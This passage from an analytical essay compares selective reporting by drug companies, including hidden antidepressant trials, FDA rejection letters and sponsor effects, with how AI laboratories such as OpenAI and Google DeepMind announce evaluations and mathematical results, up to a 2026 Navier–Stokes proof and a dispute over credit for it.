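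The eight trials that companies still hid or slanted all tested one of two drugs, vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. The manufacturers of vilazodone published its two successful trials and none of its five failures, which one review article called "astonishingly unfavorable". For desvenlafaxine, one failed trial stayed unpublished, and two others appeared only in a joint article that reported a significant benefit. That article did not use the protocol's method of handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using that method, the effect was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance.

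For the two drugs approved in 2013, the researchers found no hidden or slanted trials. That is encouraging, but the newer group includes only four drugs, and a single company's publication strategy can determine whether and how every trial of its drug is published. The group's result would have looked very different if one manufacturer had published five more articles.

### Rejection letters and press releases

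Journal articles are mainly for doctors and other researchers. An FDA decision not to approve a drug matters more to investors. The agency explains the decision to the company in a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and may recommend how to fix them. Until 2025 the agency normally kept these letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, so investors had to rely on the company's account.

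FDA researchers could compare the agency's letters declining to approve drugs with the companies' press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) split 61 letters into 687 statements of what was wrong and looked for each one in the company's press release. Companies had mentioned 93 of the statements (14%), including 22 of the 150 safety concerns and 30 of the 191 concerns about whether the drug worked. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

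The shares include cases where a company disclosed nothing from the letter. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group that wants the FDA to publish the letters, companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the release contained nothing from the letter. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company released the letter itself.

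Companies do not appear to have singled out safety for concealment. The letters contained 346 statements about matters other than safety and efficacy, and the press releases matched 41 of them (12%), a slightly lower share than for safety. Companies were much more likely to disclose that the FDA wanted a new clinical trial, which they did in 19 of 32 cases. A new trial costs money, delays sales and is hard to run in secret, so investors would probably have found out anyway.

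The counting method gives a trivial fault the same weight as a serious one, and nobody expects a short press release to reproduce a long technical letter. The researchers also worked for the FDA, whose letters they used as the standard, and a company may sincerely think the agency is wrong. These weaknesses don't explain why companies would leave out a higher death rate.

Companies disclose even less when the FDA rejects an application earlier, as too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons. Companies had issued press releases for 50 of 61 rejection letters sent after a full review. Investors often know roughly when a full review will end, so they would notice silence. The difference fits the prediction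 that bad results go unreported more often when outsiders don't know they exist. But the two studies may have covered different mixes of public and private companies, and private companies have no public shareholders to inform.

### The FDA begins to publish its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters and accused companies of often misrepresenting its reasons for rejecting their drugs. But *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all the letters concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already public in the approval files. The FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) noted that the public had never before had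 access to letters about drugs the agency had not later approved.

The FDA had considered releasing its rejection letters in 2010 but dropped the idea after companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information. In April 2026 a law firm raised the same objection in a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking for fuller redaction and a bigger role for companies in the process, and the agency stopped releasing letters. It published 14 more in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026), and proposed a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis. By 12 November it seemed to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, attribute the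 dispute partly to the FDA's reversing its long-standing position without the usual public consultation.

While the FDA was releasing its letters, companies had reason to be more careful. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns that shareholders who sue could cite any mismatch between a letter and the company's statement. Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. PharmaVoice reports that the company published a much fuller account days after the FDA posted its letter. After one set of readers failed to find the expected benefit in the scans, Ascelia had trained new readers and tried again, and the FDA objected that this might have introduced bias. Ascelia replied that the new readers had no prior knowledge of the images or the earlier results.

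Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) thought that companies had generally become more forthcoming. One company, Disc Medicine, published its letter alongside its own announcement. But the analysts' view is only an impression, because nobody has yet repeated the 2015 comparison on the newer press releases. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, also told BioSpace that the FDA would write the letters differently once it knew that the public would read them. A confidential file is useful for checking public claims partly because it was not written for the public.

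### Rofecoxib and the three missing heart attacks

The antidepressant studies compared evidence on whether the drugs worked and did not examine safety. Turner and colleagues mentioned that others had found selective publication of safety results for the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx.

Merck promoted rofecoxib as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its main evidence was the VIGOR trial, which compared the drug with one of these, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier et al., 2000), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The paper suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, which would make rofecoxib look worse by comparison even if it did no harm.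 Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

The article counted 17 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib and 4 among those taking naproxen. It omitted three more, all among patients on rofecoxib. Including them means that patients on rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, rather than about four times. The omission mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts. All three missing cases belonged to that group, in which the article had found no significant difference between the drugs.

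In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers. A memorandum that surfaced in lawsuits against Merck showed that at least two of the authors had known of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication, early enough to add them when revising the article. The editors wrote that leaving them out had made some of the article's calculations and conclusions incorrect.

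The authors defended the article in 2006, saying that the three heart attacks happened after the cutoff date in the trial's plan for counting cardiovascular events. They added that including the cases would not have changed the main finding, because the article already reported more heart attacks on rofecoxib. Merck had also given the cases to the FDA, which made them public in early 2001. The editors stood by their warning and pointed out that the trial kept counting stomach problems, where rofecoxib did better, for about a month after it stopped counting heart attacks, which the article did not disclose.

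The defence is partly right, since researchers can also distort a trial by adding late cases whenever they like. But readers needed to know that the two counts had ended on different dates. The authors could have kept the planned analysis and mentioned the three heart attacks alongside it. Merck had an obvious commercial interest, but that doesn't explain why the academic authors, who were in the majority, accepted the shorter count.

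### What compulsory registration changed

A public register of trials works somewhat like the FDA's file. Researchers record a trial and its primary outcome before they have the results, so others can later notice a missing trial or a changed outcome. The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international group of medical editors announced that their journals would accept only trials registered in advance, and registrations then rose by 73% in five months of 2005. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results.

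*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

One explanation is that researchers used to look at several outcomes and present the best one as the main result, and that registration stopped them. The 11 slanted antidepressant articles show that this kind of switching happened. However, trials that finished before ClinicalTrials.gov existed could not have registered there, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, and a new drug has less room to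 help patients who already take several effective ones. The institute may also have moved to harder questions after earlier trials settled the easier ones. Registration was also voluntary for most of the early 2000s, so comparing trials before and after 2000 is a poor test of a compulsory rule.

These trials were publicly supported, although some had industry co-sponsors. If their researchers did switch outcomes, the reason could have been a desire for publications, promotions or further grants rather than a need to please investors.

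The improvement in how antidepressant trials were reported also has several possible causes. Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had probably played a major part, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement on their own. Antidepressant makers had faced more of both than most companies. The newer trials were also three times as large, and a company may find it harder to stay silent about a trial with 440 patients than about one with 150.

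Compliance with the 2007 law was poor, which weakens the case that the law made the difference. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors had posted 41% of them within the one-year deadline and 64% by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, the opposite of what one would expect if commercial pressure were the main reason for missing results. Large companies can afford staff to handle the paperwork, and they may have more to fear from regulators. The government had done little to enforce the law, and by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study it had forgone more than $5 billion in fines.

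Even when researchers post a trial's results in a registry, the journal article may report different ones. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (2026) compared the two for trials of COVID-19 drugs. The number of serious adverse events differed in 72% of the publications, and the number of deaths in 59%. Fourteen of the published trials did not report deaths at all. Carelessness or different ways of counting can cause such differences, so not all of them are attempts to make a drug look safe. But deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, and someone who read only the journals would often have had the wrong number or none.

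Turner and colleagues favour a stronger remedy, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered registered reports by late 2021, though few major medical ones did. Registered reports address editors' preference for favourable results as well as the sponsor's, which a register alone cannot do.

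### Why the comparison with AI is limited

Nobody outside an AI laboratory is known to have a complete record of its dangerous-capability evaluations. The antidepressant researchers could report that 23 of 74 trials were unpublished because the FDA had a record of all 74. Someone trying to check a laboratory's system card in the same way would have little to compare it with. Outside testers such as SecureBio can partly check it against their own results, but they cannot tell how many tests the laboratory ran itself.

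AI tests are also harder to count than drug trials. A depression trial has a fixed dose, a fixed length and a named primary outcome, and repeating it takes many months and hundreds of patients. An AI laboratory can repeat an evaluation in an afternoon with new instructions, more attempts or a later version of the model. Some repeats draw out more of what the model can do, so not every unpublished one should count as a suppressed trial. To stop a laboratory from describing any unwelcome result as a preliminary run, a register of AI tests would have to record in advance which version the laboratory will test, how many attempts the model gets, how much effort the testers will make and what score would count as worrying.

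It is clear which results a drug company doesn't want, and all 11 slanted articles made the drug look better. An AI laboratory may gain from looking powerful or from looking safe, so researchers comparing its files with its publications would have to work out which result it wanted from each test before they could count the unwelcome ones it left out.

Some AI results are also dangerous to publish. The FDA removes trade secrets from its letters, and even this made parts of the July 2026 batch unreadable. To judge a biological test, an independent scientist would need details such as the exact task and the steps at which the model succeeded, which could help someone make a weapon. A government agency could keep those details private and publish only a list of the tests with the broad outcome of each. Outsiders would then know how many tests were run, but they would have to trust the agency's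 reading of the results, as the antidepressant researchers trusted the FDA's.

These comparisons take a long time. The FDA approved the first of the 12 older antidepressants in 1987, two decades before doctors learned how far the journals had exaggerated the drugs' effects. The correction was still useful because many patients were still taking them. AI laboratories replace their models within months, so a correction even two years late would mostly concern models that few people still used.

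## Studies of whether money causes selective reporting

Companies that need money are often younger than other companies, with fewer products and riskier projects. If their published results look too good, any of these differences could be the reason, rather than the need for money. A better test compares cases in which a financial interest changes and little else does. Economists have found several such cases among drug makers and other companies that do research.

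*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 30 studies and found that the odds of a result favouring the sponsor's product were about four times as high in company-funded research as in other research. At that ratio, if half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, about 80% of the company-funded studies would too. But a company can get more favourable results without hiding any, by paying mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work or by comparing its drug with a weak competitor. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found evidence of both practices.

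### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom ruled out both explanations by comparing trials of the same drugs. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

The full study covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials that involved the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 16 percentage points with the maker involved and 2 without, a sponsor effect of 14 points.

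Across all the drug pairs, the maker's involvement increased a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The maker's involvement also raised the chance of a statistically significant benefit by 10 percentage points, on a base of 24%. The 0.17 effect fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave more weight to trials with more patients, which suggests that it was weaker in large trials.

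These figures measure the effect of sponsorship only if the trials were otherwise comparable. Companies ran their trials about four years earlier on average, and a drug may look unusually good soon after approval if lucky results helped get it approved. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect only to 0.14. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' age or illness explained almost none of the effect, though Oostrom could not observe some differences, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

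Most of the effect seems to come from trials that companies did not publish, but the share depends on how many such trials there were. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsor effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, since only about a quarter (23%) of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. If each known unpublished trial represents four, the reduction is about 50%. If all the trials in the data are only a quarter of those conducted, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%. All these estimates have large margins of error.

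The sponsor effect also shrank from 0.22 standard deviations to about 0.07 after medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005. Among registered trials it was close to zero, but these were only 12% of the sample. Other rules and habits were changing too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Researchers could copy this design for AI. If a developer, a competitor and an independent group all gave one model the same test, a consistent gap in the developer's favour would be a sponsor effect. They would all have to use the same version of the model and try equally hard to bring out its best performance, which a competitor has little reason to do. Estimating how much of the gap came from unpublished tests would be harder, because Oostrom relied on a public register to judge how many trials were missing.

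Oostrom measured the effect of having a product to sell, which is different from being short of money. Eli Lilly had a strong reason to want good results for Prozac even when the drug was already a blockbuster. If AI developers favour their own models for the same reason, finding this bias at OpenAI would not show that fundraising caused it.

### Hiding failures or dropping weak drugs

Small drug companies are more like a business that depends on investors. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) compared them with large ones, using 12,621 results from the US trial register. Each result was a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the drug had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

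Different kinds of misconduct should leave different patterns in these numbers. If researchers adjust their analyses until a near miss becomes a success, which is known as p-hacking, results should pile up just inside the 5% threshold. If they hide failures, too few results should appear on the failing side of the threshold, without a narrow pile just inside it.

Adda and colleagues found no pile-up of results just inside the threshold for any group of sponsors. But the number of results jumped at the threshold in small companies' phase III trials, the large, late trials on which regulators mainly rely. The number stayed high beyond the threshold, which suggests that some failures were missing. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump.

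A second suspicious pattern was that the share of significant results in company-funded trials rose from 46% in phase II, when companies typically test a drug on fewer patients, to 71% in phase III. In trials funded by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases. Companies may have hidden phase III failures, but they may also have stopped developing drugs that did badly in phase II, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the rise.

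Stopping the development of some drugs early can raise a company's success rate even if it publishes every result. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs succeed in phase II, and the company takes half of the successes and a fifth of the failures into phase III. It then has 20 successful drugs and 12 unsuccessful ones. If each drug repeats its phase II result, the success rate rises from 40% in phase II to 63% in phase III.

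Adda and colleagues estimated this effect by matching phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They calculated how much a good early result increased the chance of continuing, and used this to predict the share of significant results in phase III.

| Percentage points | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 | 25.8 |
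| Explained by dropping weak drugs | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

The unexplained part for the largest companies could easily be due to chance. For smaller companies, it was too large to attribute easily to chance, and it remained large when the researchers changed the cutoff between large and small companies.

The prediction assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as a similar drug did in phase II. But phase III trials have more patients, so they detect a real benefit more easily, while lucky phase II results tend not to repeat. The larger trials make the prediction too low and the lucky results make it too high, and these errors may not cancel out. Company size is also an imperfect measure of funding pressure. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose, but they did not test either explanation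 directly.

AI laboratories can also drop weak projects early. Suppose a laboratory tries a model briefly on 50 open problems, then uses substantial computing power on the five where it makes progress. If it solves four of those, it can truthfully report four successes in five full attempts. An outsider would need the record of all 50 trials to interpret that number. Drug researchers have a similar record because companies register early trials as well as later ones.

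Looking for a jump at a threshold is harder to do with AI laboratories. In principle, it could show whether their reported scores cluster just below the level that triggers expensive safeguards. But Adda and colleagues had thousands of results on a common scale, whereas each laboratory releases only a few major models a year and rates them by its own rules.

### Young companies with one drug

An earlier study, *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), helps explain why small companies continue with weak drugs. It followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from phase I, the first tests in humans, to phase II. Their drugs had much less promising results in phase II and were less likely to reach phase III or win approval.

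Guedj and Scharfstein found that the pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. If need for money were the cause, one would expect it to be strongest among the companies with the least cash. They concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders. Managers of companies with several drugs in development gave up more readily.

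This doesn't rule out funding pressure, because a manager with no money may want to continue a failing project just as much but be unable to pay for it. But it does show that companies with plenty of cash still make bad decisions about research.

The finding also makes the results of Adda and colleagues harder to explain without selective reporting. If small companies take weaker drugs into phase III, more of their trials should fail there, yet they reported unusually good results. The two studies cover different drugs and mostly different years, so the combined evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

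OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than these companies, but each depends on a single line of products, as a young drug company does. Google can abandon an AI project and fall back on its other businesses. If Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation applies to AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic should be slower than Google to give up on a disappointing model, and Anthropic's large cash reserves should make little difference. However, the study is about which projects continue, and it provides no evidence that young companies misreport their results.

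### When investors know less about a company

Brokerage firms employ analysts to study listed companies. When a brokerage closes or merges with another, some of those companies lose an analyst through no choice of their own, and their investors can suddenly become less well informed. In *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*, Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim (2024) used these losses as a natural experiment, in which outside events do roughly what an experimenter would have done deliberately.

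The study covered 43 closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010, which affected 760 US companies that did research. These companies had an average of about 16 analysts each and lost about one relative to unaffected companies. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell the companies' shares also widened, a common sign that some traders know much less than others.

The affected companies responded by increasing their output of journal articles and conference papers by 10.5% to 12.6% relative to the other companies, mostly between the year before the loss and the year after it. The two groups had followed similar trends before the loss. The affected companies were much larger on average, but comparing them with more similar companies gave a slightly bigger effect.

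Baruffaldi and colleagues found no clear change in research spending, patents or the hiring of scientists. The companies therefore seem to have published more of the research they were already doing. They also did not issue more earnings forecasts, perhaps because investors learn little from such forecasts about research that is years away from producing a profit.

The response was strongest among financially constrained companies. Publications rose by up to 23.5% among companies that one index classed as constrained, but barely changed among those that paid dividends or had a credit rating. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that needing investors' money affects what companies disclose, in this case by leading them to disclose more.

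Baruffaldi and colleagues counted publications but did not check which results the companies withheld, so the rise they found does not necessarily mean that companies became more candid. A company that published two extra successes while hiding two failures would look the same in their data as one that had become more open. The rise was larger for higher-quality papers and for work with university scientists. That would be expected if companies wanted to impress investors, but high-quality papers can also report disappointing results.

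On a 2008 conference call, an investor asked Aastrom Biosciences, one of the companies in the sample, why it did not promote itself more to raise its share price. The chief executive, George Dunbar, replied that the company did not withhold relevant data, and that only solid clinical results that could survive peer review would attract the investors it wanted.

Peer review and journal rankings let investors judge a paper without understanding it. Solving a famous unsolved problem similarly lets them judge an AI laboratory's work, so the study gives some reason to expect more such results when investors are doubtful. But a laboratory can announce a result on its own website whenever it likes, without journal reviewers who could reject it.

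Companies in the study that relied heavily on patents published more after losing an analyst, while those that relied on them little, and so had more to lose by revealing their research, hardly changed how much they published. AI laboratories also have valuable methods to protect, so under pressure they might announce a result while keeping the method secret. The size of the effect is even harder to apply to these laboratories, because losing one analyst out of 16 is a much smaller shock than falling billions of dollars short in a funding round, and there is no reason to assume that the response would grow in proportion.

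### How share prices respond to scientific news

A company has more reason to make its results look impressive if investors react strongly to them. Baruffaldi and colleagues found that months in which a company published more than usual also had about 1% more Google searches for its share symbol and 1% more news articles. These differences are small, and the publications may not have caused them, since a company could time a paper to coincide with other news.

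Publicity about a scientific result can affect a company's value separately from the result itself, and sometimes much more. In an extreme case from 1998, the *New York Times* ran a Sunday article about possible cancer drugs from a small company called EntreMed. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They closed near $52 on Monday and stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. Investors had learned nothing new, because *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had reported the same research more than five months earlier.

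Large companies' shares move less. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) examined 24 announcements by seven big drug companies. It used an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved with the market and treats the rest of its movement as a response to the news. After good results, the median share gained 0.8% by the end of the announcement day, but half of that gain was gone a day later. After bad results, the median share lost 2.0% and recovered only partly over the next two days.

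If companies lose more from bad news than they gain from good news, they have an extra reason to keep quiet about failures. But all eight failures in Hwang's sample came from phase III, while 11 of the 16 successes came from earlier phases, so the larger losses after failures may reflect how advanced the drugs were. In Adda and colleagues' data, more than half of the results in companies' phase II trials were not significant, so early failures must have been common. They are missing from Hwang's sample either because companies seldom announced them or because they attracted too little attention for Hwang to find.

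Some investors may also learn the results early. *Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs* (Rothenstein, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2011) examined 59 phase III trials of cancer drugs. Over the 120 trading days before the announcement, the average share price rose by 13.7% at companies with good results and fell by 0.7% at those with bad ones. The difference could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). A second comparison gave stronger evidence (p = 0.03), but it deserves less trust because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. Even a real difference would not prove insider trading, because skilled investors might have guessed which drugs would work.

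Leaks would matter for studies of AI companies too. Employees may know weeks before an announcement that a model has solved a famous problem or failed a safety test. If investors hear about it, part of the price change will come early, and a study that looks only at the day of the announcement will underestimate the effect of the news. The size of drug companies' gains and losses is a poor guide to how much AI companies' share prices would move, because a phase III trial can decide whether a company may sell a product, while a mathematical proof is only indirect evidence of what a model might earn.

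A sound event study of OpenAI's or Anthropic's shares was not yet possible in early December 2026. Hwang used 300 trading days of prices to establish how each share normally moved, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks and OpenAI's were not listed. OpenAI's private valuation changed only a few times during the year, with many announcements between changes. Google's shares have a long enough history, but their price also depends on advertising and the company's other businesses, so the effect of one scientific result would be hard to detect.

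## How technology companies have announced scientific results

Nobody can yet measure how a mathematical proof affects the share price of OpenAI or Anthropic, but anyone can examine the companies' announcements. Four signs suggest that a company staged a result:

- It chose a problem that outsiders would recognise as important.
- It put far more effort into that problem than it normally would.
- It published at a convenient moment, such as just before a share sale or just after a rival's announcement.
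- It left out the denominator or the method.

These signs can all have innocent explanations. Mathematicians like famous problems too. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the best-known ones "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts, in a New York Times interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. The signs also don't indicate whether a result is true.

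### Crystals, old theorems and a test set by outsiders

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were stable enough to be worth trying to make. The company compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They thought DeepMind should have called its predictions compounds rather than materials, because a material must have some potential use.

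The critics disputed the importance of the predictions more than the calculations. DeepMind had released the predicted structures, so outsiders could check them, but it had emphasised their enormous number, which people could appreciate without knowing any chemistry. Google was very profitable at the time, so a company can evidently oversell a result even when it isn't short of money.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that the site labels a problem "open" only to mean that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

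Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is not the same as solving the problems, and a few words about the method would have prevented the misunderstanding. The episode looks more careless than planned, because an executive trying to deceive investors would probably have picked a claim that took experts longer to refute.

A company cannot choose convenient problems if somebody else sets them. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had not released. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) says OpenAI claimed to have solved six, while eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* puts the number at five. The total number of problems was public, but the two accounts also disagree about the method. eWeek reported that OpenAI had given the model no proof strategies, whereas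 Anthropic quoted a prompt that suggested a specific type of argument and warned the model that it would "have to think hard about the setup".

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a reason to find fault, but the quoted prompt is better evidence than a news site's paraphrase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the effort a "chaotic" week-long sprint and admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

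### Ten results in August 2026

At the start of August, OpenAI announced "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups, which are mathematical structures used to study symmetry. An early version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the arguments. It also translated each proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People must still check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

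OpenAI emphasised how long the ten problems had been open, which made the results easy to recognise as successes. It was also advertising a product it would release the next month. But the effort was small, as OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, took this as the total for all ten, while Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it as the cost of each.

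Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried without success. Counting those failures could greatly raise the cost per result. For example, if the ten solutions cost $2,000 in total and the model failed on 90 other problems at the same cost per attempt, OpenAI would have spent $20,000 on ten results, or $2,000 each instead of $200.

OpenAI published the model's account of how it had found each proof. However, Willison pointed out that these accounts were reconstructed from reasoning that the company kept private, and that the prompts were missing.

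Mathematicians soon complained about credit. OpenAI had originally written that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Howlett that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that the model had presented the argument as its own. Miller thought this was systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

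A second complaint concerned a proof that some groups are not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

This means that OpenAI exaggerated how stuck the experts had been, and so how far ahead of them its model was, though it doesn't make the proofs wrong. A model can reuse an argument without identifying where it came from, so the missing citations alone don't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to hide the earlier work. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and instead blamed a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". OpenAI changed the wording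 within about a week.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can break down.

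OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fairly detailed account of the work. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried the new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. They used many copies of the model, called agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another.

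The researchers divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into Lean in 17 more hours.

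OpenAI chose the most famous problems available, and executives told reporters that solving this one had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is at least a hundred times the cost of all ten August results, even on the higher reading of the August cost. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the proof in the same week it released GPT-6 Astra, while it was promoting that model's mathematical results.

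OpenAI disclosed more about its failures than it had in August. Readers could work out that it had tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. They could also see that about 130 billion of the agents' 300 billion tokens had gone to Navier–Stokes and the rest to other problems. However, one in six is a slightly unfair success rate, because OpenAI abandoned the other five problems to concentrate on the most promising one.

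Some critics thought the achievement was narrower than it sounded. ION Analytics' *OpenAI’s maths achievement could prove pyrrhic victory in battle over IPO narrative* objected that the proof involves an external force acting on the fluid, and called it "somewhat of a technical victory". But the official problem statement allows a smooth force, and OpenAI mentioned the force in its announcement. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote that statement, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

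### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to study the Euler equations. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that these equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. They had wanted more time to write it up clearly, but published it just before midnight on 7 September because OpenAI had heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours after the pair published.

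According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had already been working on Navier–Stokes and turned to "forcing", the use of an external force, after learning of the pair's progress. He asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could have helped. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

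OpenAI denied the allegations. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the company had solved the Euler problem by completely different means and had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. Its Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI said nobody had looked at the pair's data, but it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair had solved the forced Euler problem first.

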